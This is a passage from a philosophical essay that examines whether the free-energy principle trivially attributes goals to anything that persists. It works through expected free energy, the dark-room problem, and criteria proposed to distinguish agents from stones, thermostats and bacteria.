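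*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes being a model from having one. To an external observer, the governor *is* a model of its environment. This recalls Ashby's claim that every good regulator of a system must become a model of it, which Millidge and colleagues see behind the free-energy principle. A brain that computes predictions and corrects them would *have* a model. According to the commentary, scientists can be justified in supposing that a system has a model if this leads them to testable predictions they would not otherwise have made. The governor doesn't seem to meet this condition, because anyone who knows the weights and linkages can already predict what it will do.

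### Whether the inference is window-dressing

Friston and colleagues ask whether it is tenable to call the flow inference, or whether this is "just teleological window-dressing". They ask because the flow lowers free energy, the sum of surprisal and divergence, in a different way from variational inference in statistics. When statisticians use variational inference, the data are fixed, so the surprisal is fixed too, and they can lower free energy only by reducing the divergence. The woman at the window did this when she revised her even odds on rain. In the lemma, the divergence is zero from the start, and only surprisal changes.

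Friston and colleagues answer by way of Bayesian filtering. A Bayesian filter estimates something that keeps changing from a stream of noisy measurements, as when a radar system tracks an aircraft. It predicts where the aircraft will be next, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects its estimate. To get a similar equation for a particle, Friston and colleagues describe each of its variables by its value, its rate of change, the rate at which that changes, and so on. If the arrow marks this longer list and *D* replaces each entry by the next one, the most likely internal path satisfies

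$$\dot{\vec{\mu}} = D\vec{\mu} - \nabla_{\vec{\mu}}F$$

The *D* term is the prediction and the gradient term is the correction. Without active states, this is the equation of a generalized Bayesian filter. The extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering tool, is a special case. Friston and colleagues say that this takes them beyond "as if" arguments.

The connection is genuine, and it explains why their simulations work. But it proves less than they suggest. They introduce the equation as a convenient way to recover the most likely path, and any solution converges to that path if the surprisal has a single minimum of the right shape. On the path itself, however, the gradient is zero, so the correction term vanishes. A precise particle is always on this path. It therefore goes where the filter's estimate would end up, but it doesn't make the corrections by which a filter gets there. (The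 equation is also exact only for linear systems, and otherwise holds for short periods.)

Also, even a very simple circuit can be equivalent to a filter. In a circuit made of a resistor and a capacitor, the voltage across the capacitor is a smoothed version of the incoming signal. With the right components, and for one kind of slowly drifting signal in noise, this voltage equals the estimate that a Kalman filter gives once it has settled. If an engineer then connects a signal that drifts ten times as fast, the voltage lags behind, and she can call the circuit badly tuned because she knows which signal she built it for. Under the lemma's stipulation, the new signal changes the joint density, and therefore the "belief" assigned to each voltage, so the circuit can never be badly tuned.

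Friston and colleagues' own simulation of handwriting has more substantial beliefs. The joints of a simulated arm obey Newton's laws, but the generative model contains a set of points that take turns attracting the finger, with strengths that rise and fall like populations of predators and prey. No such points act on the joints. The arm moves to reduce the difference between the movements it senses and those the model predicts, and the finger traces something like the letters *j* and *a*. One of the internal variables responds to downstrokes but not to upstrokes, both when the arm is writing and when it is only "watching" the same movements.

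In this case anyone can compare the model with the arm and see where they differ, because the researchers wrote the model separately rather than deriving it from the arm's blanket or from how often the arm is in each position. To show that an animal has beliefs of this kind, a biologist would have to find something in the animal that serves the same function as those extra equations.

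## From beliefs to goals, and the charge that the goals are trivial

In the handwriting simulation, the arm's model contains points that attract the finger. Without something like those points, no belief would have moved the arm. Even an exact belief about where the sugar is would not by itself determine which way a bacterium swims. Some places also have to count as better than others. In the free-energy literature, the prior preference determines which outcomes count as better, and it enters through the expected free energy.

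### Where preference enters

Expected free energy scores a course of action π before the agent takes it. With outcomes *o* and hidden causes *s*, the score is

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\ln P(o)\big]}_{\text{expected cost}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[D_{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid \pi)\big]\Big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

*P* is the prior preference, so −ln *P*(*o*) is higher for outcomes the agent prefers less. The first term averages this quantity over the outcomes the agent expects from π. The second is how much the agent expects the outcome to change its belief about the hidden causes. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) also includes a term for what the agent would learn about the fixed parameters of its model, and scores longer plans by adding up the values for successive actions.

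Suppose a mouse can stay in its burrow tonight and eat a few old seeds, which will leave it underfed, or go out to a bramble that has ripe berries with probability one half. If there are berries it will be well fed, and if not it will be underfed. Its prior preference gives "well fed" a probability of 0.9 and "underfed" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities give scores of 0.11 for being well fed and 2.30 for being underfed. Staying in has an expected score of 2.30 and gives the mouse no information. Going out has an expected score of 1.20, and learning whether the bramble has berries is an information gain of 0.69, which lowers the score to 0.51. The mouse favours the lower score, so it goes out.

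The same quantity has another form, which *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) also gives:

$$G(\pi)=D_{KL}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]$$

The first term is the risk, which is the divergence between the outcomes the agent expects and the outcomes it prefers. The second term measures how uncertain the outcome would remain if the agent knew the hidden cause. For the mouse this is zero, because the berries determine the outcome.

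The argument now depends on where the 0.9 comes from. In the path version of the principle, Friston and colleagues take the preference from the particle itself by interpreting the surprisal of its sensory paths as cost. An outcome's cost then reflects only how rare it is, so the derivation would be the same if the word "cost" were replaced with "rarity".

The other half of the formula also has a debatable origin. Variational free energy adds a divergence to surprisal, so its average over future observations can't be lower than the expected cost, whereas expected free energy can be lower because it subtracts the information gain. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives that plain average and contrasts it with the standard expression in the literature. On the plain average, with exact beliefs afterwards, the mouse would still go out, at 1.20 against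 2.30, but curiosity would not affect the choice.

These choices are easy to overlook. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, starts from systems that keep their structure over time. It models them as if they minimized variational free energy, then treats their active states as minimizing expected free energy, "which governs future-directed, goal-seeking behavior".

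### Preferences observed and preferences written down

An observer can watch a mouse for a year and use the frequencies of its outcomes as its preferences. If the mouse goes out every night and is well fed on half of them, *P* gives each outcome a probability of one half. The risk of going out is then zero, and the risk of staying in is 0.69. If another mouse never leaves its burrow and is underfed every night, its risk of staying in is zero. Its risk of going out is infinite, because it has never been well fed and *P* therefore gives that outcome a probability of zero.

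So both mice do exactly what they prefer. Any other mouse would too, whatever it did at night, because the calculation compares the mouse's usual outcomes with themselves. If a thing's preferences are its own statistics, it pursues them by definition.

An engineer who builds an agent, by contrast, writes *P* down herself. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) simulates agents that start in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and have to reach the bottom right. The researchers varied whether the preference for the goal was "hard" or "soft", and whether it also covered the steps along the way, which they call goal shaping. In agents without goal shaping, some plans that fail the task had a remarkably low expected free energy. The researchers had chosen the goal corner before any agent moved, so they could tell that these plans were failures.

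The probabilities in such a model do not have to be frequencies. A designer can turn any bounded cost into a probability by making *P*(*o*) proportional to *e* raised to minus the cost, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. A commenter on the blog post *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* points out that one can always convert between probabilities and costs this way. A rescue robot may have a prior preference of 0.99 for finding a survivor and still have that preference after searching the rubble for weeks without finding anyone, even though its record doesn't show it.

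Animals fit neither description neatly. Nobody wrote down a mouse's preferences, but the mouse may contain something with the same function as the engineer's distribution, such as a hunger signal. A physiologist could look for such a mechanism without counting the mouse's meals.

### The triviality argument

Critics have made the charge of triviality in many ways, and one can put the core of it as follows.

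1. A thing that persists has states that are probable for it.
2. A thing prefers a state to the extent that the state is probable for it.
3. A thing pursues a goal if its behaviour tends towards states that it prefers.
4. The behaviour of a thing that persists tends towards the states that are probable for it.
5. Therefore everything that persists pursues goals.

Premises 1 and 4 follow from what the principle means by persisting, and premise 3 defines pursuing a goal fairly broadly. The argument is valid, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion has good reason to examine premise 2, that what is probable is what is preferred. It is less clear exactly what is wrong with the conclusion, and people object to it for different reasons.

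One complaint is that the principle gives goals to too many things, including the stone, a pendulum at rest, and perhaps a cubic metre of smoke until it disperses. The word "goal" ordinarily distinguishes some things from others, but it no longer does if all of these have goals. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, describe a similar problem with formal definitions of agency, some of which count thermostats or even soap bubbles as agents.

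A more serious complaint is that a system cannot fail to meet its goals. Suppose a woman catches an infection, and her temperature rises from 37 degrees to 40 and never comes down. After a year, the density of her temperatures over that year has a mean of 40. If the standard deviation is still half a degree, the surprisal of 37 is 18 nats higher than that of 40. If surprisal measures how strongly she prefers to avoid a state, 40 degrees is now her preferred temperature, and a drug that brought her back to 37 would put her in a state she strongly prefers to avoid. She could then fail only through chance fluctuations, such as the roughly one reading in forty-four that falls below 39.

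A defender may want to use a longer record. If the woman was healthy for thirty years before the infection, 37 is still her most probable temperature overall. But if she lives for another thirty-five years with the fever, at some point 40 becomes more probable, although nothing about her changes on that day. Using other people's records instead gives the doctor's answer, but for the wrong reason. The doctor's standard is what is healthy, whereas those records show only what is characteristic, and in a village where most people have intestinal worms, having worms is characteristic.

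The record also doesn't distinguish between cases that we would want to keep separate. In a fever, the body maintains a higher temperature, so a patient whose target is 40°C may start to shiver if she cools to 39. A man who overheats in a ship's engine room may also be at 40 all afternoon, but he is sweating as much as he can, and only the heat of the room keeps him from returning to 37. The patient is at her body's current target and the man is above his, yet judging by temperature alone, we would conclude that both prefer 40.

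The difficulty is general because of the complete class theorem, a standard result in decision theory. For any cost function, some prior beliefs make a system's observed behaviour optimal, and for any prior beliefs, some cost function does. Hohwy, who defends the principle, explains that active inference removes this ambiguity by absorbing costs into prior beliefs. If a system departs from its past pattern of decisions, the best explanation is then that its prior beliefs have changed, and he acknowledges that this seems to eliminate the idea of an incorrect decision.

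The remaining complaint is that the goal explains nothing, because the observer has derived it from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Saying that the second mouse stays in its burrow because it prefers to be there only restates that it is usually there. Such a "preference" can still help with prediction, since a year of records is a decent guide to what the mouse will do next week. Past Julys are also a decent guide to July weather in Seville, but we don't explain the heat by saying that the city prefers to be hot.

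Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain and AI safety, makes this last complaint in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that anything one can derive from the principle also follows directly from its premises, which are roughly that a thing has homeostasis and keeps its body intact. When someone goes further and claims that the principle implies that organisms do something, he suggests trying to imagine a very simple thing with homeostasis that doesn't do it. For example, an organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn, so the principle can't imply that organisms learn about their surroundings.

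Byrnes also doubts that the redescription helps anyone think. A thermostat switches on a heater when a metal coil moves past a set point. In active inference terms, it "predicts" that the room will stay at a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. He asks what happens if the coil is a bit sticky, or if two thermostats have to agree before the heater comes on. People who think of the thermostat as a feedback controller can answer easily, and he bets that people who think of it as predicting would struggle. He also complains that this usage blurs the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which is designed to produce a signal now that matches another signal later.

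Gardner and Baulin, both of the Active Inference Institute, also argue that using words such as "preferences" and "goals" risks attributing cognitive processes to a system that may contain only statistical or physical mechanisms. The preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* is much harsher, accusing the principle of "rebranding tautology as insight" and of presenting ordinary feedback control as active inference. Hohwy, in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, had already granted that the theory may seem "either too ambitious or too trivial to be taken seriously".

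### Useful tautologies

Friston and colleagues themselves call the free-energy principle almost tautological, so showing that it is tautological does not refute it. In a footnote, they suggest that Noether's theorem may be a better comparison than the principle of least action. Emmy Noether proved that if the laws of physics have a symmetry, a corresponding quantity stays constant. It follows, for example, that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum. The theorem is mathematics, so no experiment could refute it, but physicists would be much worse off without it.

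Byrnes uses the same comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that a physicist who tried to avoid Noether's theorem would keep running into it, whereas he has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free-energy principle than without it. A commenter rewrote his objections as objections to Hamiltonian mechanics, which also applies to everything and which physicists find indispensable. Byrnes answered that nobody would say that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics. He thinks it is the same kind of mistake to say that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimize free energy.

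The comparison with Noether's theorem is a good defence of parts of the theory. For instance, one might not have guessed the link between a particle's most likely path and a Bayesian filter from the starting assumptions. But the comparison does not defend the step to preference, because Premise 2 only renames a probability distribution, whereas Noether's theorem derives a conserved quantity from something distinct, a symmetry.

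### What an experiment can test

Defenders of the free-energy principle locate its empirical content in active inference and in specific generative models. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, writes that the core criticism of the principle is its generality. He reports that some researchers also find the predictions of active inference too similar to those of other theories to count as falsifiable. He cites Friston's remark that falsifiability is not a clear goal for a mathematical construct such as the principle, and adds that active inference is falsifiable.

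Byrnes gives the example of a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the lizard learns from rewards, with warmth as the reward when it is cold. Roman Leventov, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), answers that this description is no more justified in advance than one in terms of active inference. He thinks scientists should test which algorithm better predicts what the lizard does, and he adds that active inference includes one form of reward learning as a limiting case.

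That is a fair reply, as long as the preferences are fixed before the test. A biologist might measure the temperature at which the lizard's muscles work best, find that it is 35 degrees, and use this as the model's prior preference. The model then predicts that the lizard will leave a rock at 30 degrees for one at 35. If the lizard stays where it is and no other part of the model accounts for this, the model is wrong. But if she then changes the preference to 30 degrees, the model fits again. By the complete class theorem, she could make it fit almost anything the lizard did in this way.

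Leventov also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of *Pong*. They designed the experiment with active inference in mind and reported apparent learning within five minutes of play. The neurons might have learned nothing, so the experiment did test a hypothesis about neurons, but the free-energy principle would have applied just as well to a culture that never improved.

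### Goals in the eye of the observer

Defenders can also reply that they only describe systems as if they had goals, and never claimed that a stone has an inner goal. For brains, Friston thinks the mathematical equivalence "licences a teleological or functionalist interpretation", which allows us to describe the brain in terms of purposes without showing that there are purposes inside it.

Some recent work suggests that other accounts of goals cannot offer much more. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to detect goals from behaviour or by probing a system's internal states. It concludes that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but an observer must first choose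 which system to treat as the agent, what goal to attribute to it, and how to interpret it. None of these seems to be an inherent property of the system.

If that is right, depending on an observer makes the free-energy principle no worse than its rivals. But it matters how the observer chooses the goal. An observer who decides that a thermostat is there to keep a room at 20 degrees can conclude that it has failed when the room is at 14. If the observer instead infers the goal from the room's temperature record, they can never conclude that the thermostat has failed in a room that is always at 14.

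### Hohwy's argument that existing involves norms

Hohwy's reply is more ambitious. He argues that the principle explains how what a system would do can differ from what it should do, and that this difference follows from an analysis of what it is to exist.

He starts from the problem that a system can't tell whether its sensations are surprising unless it knows its own model, and it is hard to see how it could know this. If a teacher labels its sensations, the labels are just more sensations to assess. If someone builds the model into its wiring, the system reacts as it is wired to, and we can no longer distinguish correct reactions from incorrect ones. Suppose it has always responded "dog" to dogs and now responds "dog" to a sheep. Nothing in its wiring shows whether this is a mistake or whether its concept was dog-or-sheep all along.

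Hohwy's solution relies on the difference between the belief *q* and the exact posterior. The exact posterior is what the system should believe, since Bayes' rule prescribes how to weigh evidence against prior belief. The system brings *q* closer to the exact posterior by lowering its free energy. Free energy only has to fall on average over time, so *q* may be wrong at any given moment, as when the system mistakes a sheep for a dog. The system also needs no further rule to minimize free energy, because on Hohwy's analysis, to exist is to minimize it. He distinguishes this from the idea that systems minimize surprisal in order to survive, which would assume a goal from the start.

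This allows error only if *q* can differ from the exact posterior, which the usual stipulation in the free energy lemma rules out. Even then, the errors are errors of belief. The woman with the fever may believe that her temperature is 38 degrees when it is 40, and by Bayes' rule she should revise this belief when she reads the thermometer. But Bayes' rule does not make 40 degrees too high, because it takes her prior preference as given.

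Hohwy can add that she may also choose a bad plan, such as piling on blankets when she wants to cool down. This is a real failure in action, and expected free energy can represent it, but only if what she wants is something other than a summary of where her plans have usually led.

### Leaving agency to active inference

Leventov's defence concedes the most, which makes it more convincing. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he agrees that the principle is a tautology and accepts that it "implies that even rocks 'learn' about their environment", in the sense that a rock's temperature is its inference about the temperature outside. But he denies that the principle is a theory of agency. In the path version, a particle's internal path encodes beliefs about the external path over the same period, so these beliefs are about the present. Active inference introduces preferences, which are beliefs about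 the future.

He quotes the sentence in which Friston and colleagues move from beliefs about the current state of affairs to the most likely path into the future, and says it doesn't convince him. He therefore regards active inference as a theory that the principle inspired, in which preferences and the tendency to act on them are assumptions. He considers these assumptions no more arbitrary than those reward learning would need to serve as a general theory of agency.

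Leventov thus avoids the triviality argument by rejecting premise 2 for agents. The rock has characteristic temperatures but no preferences, since nobody has any reason to include beliefs about the future in a model of it. But on this view, a system no longer has a goal just because it persists. Anyone who wants to attribute a goal to it has to add that goal as an extra assumption and find evidence for it.

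### Which complaint survives

If "goal" means a tendency, it is a weak objection that everything has goals. Stones do have tendencies, and the principle can describe them mathematically. The objection that the goals explain nothing is correct when an observer infers preferences from the behaviour they are meant to explain. It doesn't apply to the grid agents, or to a model that derives the lizard's preferred temperature from its muscles.

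The one complaint that the replies don't answer is that, under the principle, no system can fail to achieve its goals. Those who call the principle a tautology concede this, and so do those who say that the goals are only as-if goals. Hohwy's norms allow for mistaken beliefs and bad plans, but if a system's preferences are defined by the statistics of its own states, its usual condition can't be contrary to them. Yet a system can miss a target for years, as a thermostat does in a house with a broken boiler. A preference distribution can represent such a target only if it is based on something other than the temperatures the house has actually had.

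### The dark room

An older puzzle about predictive theories of the brain bears on where that source might be. If an animal acts to keep surprisal low, why doesn't it find a dark, quiet room and stay there, where nothing unpredictable would happen to it?

*The Problems with Prediction* separates several worries, including whether such theories have any empirical content when researchers apply them very widely, whether they can specify which environment an animal will seek out if it isn't the dark room, and whether they can then account for exploration. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, presents the puzzle as an important dilemma. He had argued earlier that solutions based on predictive coding, a specific theory of how the brain handles prediction errors, are either empirically inadequate or impossible to compute in practice. He thought the free-energy principle might escape the problem,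 but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world.

A dark room offers no information, so curiosity gives a reason to leave it, but only while there is something to learn outside. Suppose the mouse's prior preference now gives being underfed a probability of 0.6. Staying in scores 0.51. Going out would score 0.71 without the information gain of 0.69, which lowers the score to 0.02, so the mouse goes out to look at the bramble. In this example, curiosity gets it out of the burrow as long as the preferred probability of being underfed is below 0.8. Once it has seen the berries, it has nothing more to learn. If it can count on finding them tomorrow, going out scores 0.92 and staying in still scores 0.51, so it stays at home and eats old seeds.

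The usual answer to the dark-room objection is that the animal's model gives the dark room a low probability. Animals eat, drink and move about, so starving in the dark is a very rare state for their kind. This is plausible, but it works only if the low probability does not depend on where the individual animal has actually been. If it did, a man who had spent ten years in an unlit cell would count as preferring darkness, because darkness would be his most characteristic state. But he would leave if somebody unlocked the door.

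A defender can use the statistics of people in general, most of whom are not in dark cells. This gives the right answer for the prisoner but the wrong one for a hermit who is happy in his cave. Natural selection offers a better source of prior preferences. A mouse that has never been well fed still gets hungry, perhaps because natural selection gave animals mechanisms that make them hungry when food runs low, regardless of their own history. A modeller could represent the effect of those mechanisms as a prior preference. Klein himself reached a similar, hopeful conclusion, that organisms may embody motivation in various ways, all consistent with an idealized principle. Finding out which way a given animal uses would then require studying its body.

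## Attempts to separate stones and pendulums from agents

Defenders of the free-energy principle agree that a stone doesn't have goals in the way a mouse does, and several have proposed conditions that a mouse meets and a stone doesn't. Stones and mice are easy to tell apart, so a better test of each condition is how it classifies intermediate cases such as pendulums, thermostats and bacteria. Any condition that doesn't follow from a system's persistence also needs its own evidence.

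Neither a steady state nor self-evidencing can serve as the condition that separates agents from other systems. *A Matter of Time* includes candles among the things that can be described by a steady state, and Hohwy attributes self-evidencing to every self-organizing system.

### Inert, active and conservative particles

In *Path integrals*, Friston and colleagues sort particles by three distinctions. The first is between active particles, which have active states, and inert particles, which have none. They write that this "precludes any form of panpsychism", the view that everything has a mind. They reason that the blanket hides a particle's internal states, so others can detect its beliefs only through what it does. If a particle has no active states, its interior affects nothing outside, and no observation could show whether it has beliefs. They give the interior of a black hole as an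 example and conclude that claims about minds can only concern active particles.

But this limits what people can claim to know and leaves open which things have beliefs. The mathematics still assigns beliefs to inert particles, whose interior follows the equation of a Bayesian filter. A blanket also doesn't hide an interior from someone with the right tools. Friston and colleagues mention that neuroscientists breach the brain's blanket in post-mortem studies and invasive procedures. A geologist can likewise saw a stone in half to examine its interior.

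It is also doubtful that a stone is inert. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) point out that a pebble gives off heat, diverts the water around it and affects how its neighbours move. They suggest treating its surface molecules as sensory states, the molecules just beneath as active states, and the rest as internal states. The active layer then affects the outside only through the surface. If only neighbouring molecules interact, this arrangement satisfies the strict coupling pattern, which makes the pebble an active particle. The only inert particles are then things whose interior affects nothing else.

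Friston's 2019 monograph separated inert from active particles by "information length", which roughly measures how much variety there is in a thing's internal states. van Es and Kirchhoff grant that a single pebble has little variety. But a shingle beach also has a blanket, and it contains many pebbles that respond differently to waves and warmth. They argue that one can imagine larger and more complex systems of this kind until the information length resembles that of a bacterium. Information length therefore gives, at best, a difference of degree between inert and active particles.

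Among active particles, Friston and colleagues distinguish dissipative ones, which fluctuate at random, from conservative ones, whose own fluctuations are negligible. They derive that the surprisal of a conservative particle's behaviour equals its expected free energy, so its most likely behaviour looks like a search for preferred sensations and for information. But a warm boulder is also an active particle with negligible fluctuations, so its behaviour would look purposeful too.

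One part of expected free energy measures how ambiguous the particle's sensations would be. A conservative particle has no noise in its senses, so this part is at its minimum whatever the particle does. Friston and colleagues call it redundant for describing such particles, but say that modellers keep it in applications so that simulated agents will look for unambiguous situations. In those applications, the modeller has put the agent's preference for clear evidence into the formula.

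### Strange particles

The third distinction carries most of the weight for agency. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states don't directly influence its internal states:

$$f_\mu(s,a,\mu)=f_\mu(s,\mu)$$

Whatever such a particle does can reach its interior only by way of its senses. Its own actions are then hidden causes of what it senses, much as the weather is. Friston and colleagues also require that its most likely internal path encode a belief about both the outside and its own actions:

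$$q_{\boldsymbol{\mu}}(\eta,a)=p(\eta,a\mid s)$$

Here the letters stand for whole paths. The name "strange particle" refers to Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loops", in which moving up through a series of levels leads back to the start. Because a strange particle has beliefs about its own actions, Friston and colleagues think it has apparent agency.

Their example is a fish. Someone watching it sees it search for food. But they suggest that the fish believes it is being carried through the water and that, luckily, this brings food to its mouth. The fish doesn't know that it is the agent and that its own body makes this belief come true. They add that a fish could still learn which of its internal signals precede which sensations, and so discover that it has some control. To recognize that it causes its own actions, it might need a deeper model, with beliefs about how certain its other beliefs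 are.

This account coherently explains how a belief can produce an action, but it does not show that the fish wants the food. If the belief only summarizes how often fish of this kind have had food in their mouths, it is a frequency, and calling it a preference raises the same difficulties as the case of the mouse that never left its burrow.

In one of their simulations, an agent makes eight eye movements across a picture of a face to decide whether the face is upright, inverted or rotated. The researchers suppressed its preferences, so it chooses each movement for the information it expects to gain. It expects to learn little more from a place it has just looked at, so it looks elsewhere, as people tend to do. The agent behaves this way because the researchers programmed it to calculate expected free energy for each possible movement.

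Friston and colleagues say they have been "deliberately vague about the timescale" over which expected free energy applies. Some particles may look only a moment ahead, like a bacterium following a chemical, while others may look far into the future and be curious. The definition of "strange" therefore covers both a near-reflex and a ten-year plan without distinguishing them.

### A thermostat that counts as strange

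The following test of the definition is invented here and does not come from Friston and colleagues. A thermostat has a sensor *s*, a comparator μ that compares the sensor's reading with the set point, and a switch *a* that controls the heating. The switch is a smooth one, which can supply any amount of heat. Let η be the temperature of the room, and measure every variable from its value when the room is exactly at the set point. The flows are

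$$f_\eta=a-\eta,\qquad f_s=\eta-s,\qquad f_\mu=-s-\mu,\qquad f_a=\mu-a$$

Suppose draughts make the room's temperature fluctuate, while fluctuations in the electronics are too small to matter. The thermostat is then conservative. No flow depends on both the room and the comparator, so the strict coupling pattern holds. The comparator's flow doesn't contain *a*, so the switch doesn't directly influence the comparator.

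The comparator must also encode a belief about the room and the switch. Rearranging its equation gives *s* = −μ − *μ̇*, so the comparator's path determines the sensor's path. The sensor's path determines the room's temperature, which is *s* + *ṡ*, and, together with the switch's starting position, everything the switch has done. The comparator's path therefore corresponds to an exactly correct belief about the room and the thermostat's own heating, and the thermostat is a strange particle.

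Some electronic thermostats have an extra wire that feeds the switch's position back into the comparator. The heating then turns off at a slightly higher temperature than it turns on, which stops the switch from clicking on and off every few seconds. Because the switch now directly influences the comparator, the thermostat is no longer strange. But thermostats with and without the wire both keep the room near 20 degrees, and it would be odd if a wire that prevents clicking removed a thermostat's agency.

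A bacterium meets the criteria for an agent less well than the simpler thermostat does. Its flagella share an energy supply with much of its inner chemistry, so swimming directly changes its internal states. It is also small enough for random fluctuations to matter, so it isn't conservative.

Friston and colleagues could answer that they describe only the simplest case, and that what matters is whether some internal states are hidden from action, as some of a bacterium's may well be. This answer doesn't exclude the thermostat, but they may not want to exclude it. They write that sentient behaviour can be so elementary as to be trivial, and that a thermostat has only "a weak sort of sentient behaviour" from the perspective of something with a richer model, such as a person. The definition does exclude the pebble, because the pebble's active layer conducts heat directly into its interior. It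 does so through a condition on how a system's parts affect one another, which pebbles don't meet even though they last for thousands of years.

### Pendulums and bacteria

Two pendulum clocks on a common support can gradually fall into step, because each slightly shakes the other. In a simple model, the angle φ by which one is ahead of the other in its cycle changes at the rate

$$\dot{\varphi}=-2k\sin\varphi$$

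where *k* is the strength of the connection. If *k* is 0.1 per minute and the clocks start 30 degrees apart, they are about 4 degrees apart ten minutes later. An observer can call each pendulum's position an estimate of the other's, and call φ a prediction error that both of them reduce.

Kiverstein and colleagues describe the behaviour of connected pendulums as "mere" active inference, a term Kirchhoff, Parr and others introduced in 2018. They say that inference here is only a description. The pendulums cannot change their relation to each other, because neither can loosen the connection or swing at another time of day. In adaptive active inference, a system uses the expected free energy of its future states to select actions that change its relation to its surroundings. Kiverstein and colleagues cite the example of a bacterium, simulated by Tschantz and others, that learned to swim towards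 nutrients in this way.

Coupled pendulums don't readily fit even the description as inference. When two pendulums are joined by a light spring, the state of each consists of its angle and its speed. The speed is a sensory state because the other pendulum acts directly on it, and the angle is an active state because it acts on the other pendulum. This leaves no internal states, so the pendulum isn't a particle by the definition in *Path integrals*. Treating the clocks' common support as the boundary doesn't help, because the support responds to both clocks, as the middle room responds to both of its neighbours.

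It is hard to tell whether a system selects actions by expected free energy. A modeller could give a thermostat a prior preference for a warm room. On a cold day, "heating on" would then have a lower expected free energy than "heating off", and the heating would come on. The thermostat would now fit the definition of adaptive active inference, although only the modeller's description of it had changed. To show that the bacterium is different, one would need evidence that something inside it compares the options.

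Kiverstein and colleagues also use an older idea that depends less on the choice of model. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo calls a system adaptive if it can tell whether its tendencies lead towards or away from the limits of its viability, and can reverse the ones that lead towards those limits before it reaches them. A bacterium appears to do this when it changes course as sugar becomes scarcer, while there is still enough to live on. A thermostat has no such limits. If the boiler breaks and the room freezes, the thermostat will work as well as before once somebody repairs the boiler.

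This idea requires an asymmetry between organism and environment, because only the organism regulates their interaction. If the principle's mathematics fits only symmetrical interactions, as Aguilera and his co-authors argue, it doesn't apply to such organisms. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to conclude this. They regard the principle's generality as an advantage, since it can cover both the pendulums and the bacterium. But a principle that covers both doesn't distinguish between them, so they take the distinction from enactivism.

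### Considering what might happen

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, use a much stricter criterion. They think adaptive behaviour is too widespread to be a mark of cognition, since even bacteria show it. In their view, cognition begins when a creature can detach itself from the present and consider what would happen if it acted differently. They compare three imaginary creatures to show what this ability adds.

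The simplest is loosely modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*. It expects its receptors to be full of nutrient molecules, and it registers an error when they are not. If the error has shrunk since the last sample, it keeps swimming in the same direction. If the error has grown, it tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction. On average this takes it towards food. But it has no record of where it has been, so a trivial dip in the signal can make it tumble out of a rich patch. Corcoran and colleagues describe it as locked in "a perpetual present". (Real *E. coli* does better, because it combines samples over time.)

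Their next creature has an internal clock. It lives in a liquid that becomes colder and thicker at night, when swimming takes more energy. The creature comes to associate part of its cycle with high energy use and moves its most demanding chemistry to the warmer hours. It can even act against its current evidence by becoming active at the usual time on an unusually cold morning. This wastes energy, but cold at that hour usually doesn't mean it is still night. The creature can anticipate the future but can't compare possible futures.

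The third creature can make that comparison because its model includes the consequences of actions it may never take, and it scores those actions by expected free energy. Corcoran and colleagues illustrate such planning with a hungry person who could order from a nearby fast-food restaurant. Buying ingredients and cooking instead would leave her hungry for longer, but she may prefer the result for her health or bank balance. A creature that plans this way has a goal in the same sense as the traveller to Leeds.

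The two accounts classify the same bacterium differently. Kiverstein and colleagues use Tschantz's simulation to model a bacterium that selects its actions by expected free energy, whereas Corcoran and colleagues model a similar creature that swims without evaluating its actions this way. The bacterium can swim towards sugar in either model, so we can't tell which account is right from that behaviour alone.

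The same uncertainty affects larger animals. Corcoran and colleagues point out that a rabbit might time its foraging to balance food against the risk from predators without being able to represent that trade-off, because the balance could be built into its daily rhythm. To find out whether it compares options, a biologist would have to put the rabbit in a situation its rhythm hasn't prepared it for, such as facing a new predator that hunts at an unusual hour, and see what it does the first time it has the relevant information.

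A system can also compare possible futures in pursuit of a goal that isn't its own. A car's navigation system may compare dozens of routes, but the driver chooses the destination. This example doesn't refute Corcoran and colleagues, because they propose their criterion for biological cognition. The criterion concerns how animals meet needs they already have.

Corcoran and colleagues have a useful argument about where those needs come from. They consider a creature that never acts on its surroundings and only adjusts its interior. When food becomes scarce, it slows its metabolism, and as food becomes scarcer, it slows further and eventually starves. It could last only in a place that happened to suit it perfectly. This comes close to deriving action from persistence, but it works only for something that needs food, and a stone lasts very well without ever acting to obtain anything.

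### Having to keep oneself going

van Es and Kirchhoff build on this difference. Their question, which they call the pebble challenge, is whether the free-energy principle has anything specific to say about life if its mathematics applies equally well to pebbles. They answer with the enactivist notion of autonomy, which combines two conditions.

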